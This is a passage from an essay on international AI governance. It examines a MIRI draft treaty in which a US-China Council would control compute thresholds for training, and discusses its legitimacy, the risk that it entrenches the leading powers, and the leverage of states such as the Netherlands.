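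On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China, not its "strangulation". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Florida. Defence officials had discussed crisis communication in Washington in early November, and a group that tries to prevent unsafe encounters at sea had met in Shanghai later that month. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. An AI treaty would need agreement on subjects that both governments guard far more closely than these.

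### Two powers ruling without the rest

If the two countries reached such a treaty, more than 190 others would have to follow it. Under the MIRI draft, the Council would choose which of them could join its discussions, and only the Council could change a threshold permanently. An Indian or French company could lose the right to train a model because of a decision on which its government had no vote. Governments that consider a rule illegitimate are less likely to enforce it willingly, and the two powers would struggle to monitor every data centre without local help.

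The rule could also preserve the leaders' advantage. In mid-2025, MIRI counted 50 to 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Their owners could keep using them, while a country that had none could not train its own. The two powers might be slow to lift the ban, even after researchers had solved the safety problems, because it would keep competitors out. They could also overlook each other's violations, and smaller states would have few means of finding out.

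Supporters can answer that this arrangement would bind its founders more tightly than the nuclear one did. The United States and China would have to stop their own largest training runs and admit each other's inspectors, and people everywhere would benefit from the lower risk. Members could still buy chips for permitted uses. A small council can change a threshold within days, whereas a worldwide negotiation might take years. A wider treaty without these two countries would leave most frontier training unregulated.

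This argument gives good reason to let the United States and China begin, particularly if the danger is close, but little reason to leave them in sole charge for decades. Other states could make their cooperation conditional on a date for widening the Council, an independent inspectorate that reports to every member, or a vote on when to end the ban.

Some other countries have leverage over the two powers. MIRI expects that the Council might admit countries with particular influence over AI development, and no system for tracking chips would work without the Netherlands, whose machines print the most advanced ones. The Dutch government could demand a seat before agreeing to restrict sales. Kenya and Moldova, which signed the Call for Control alongside the Netherlands, supply nothing essential to the two powers and would depend on others to bargain for them.
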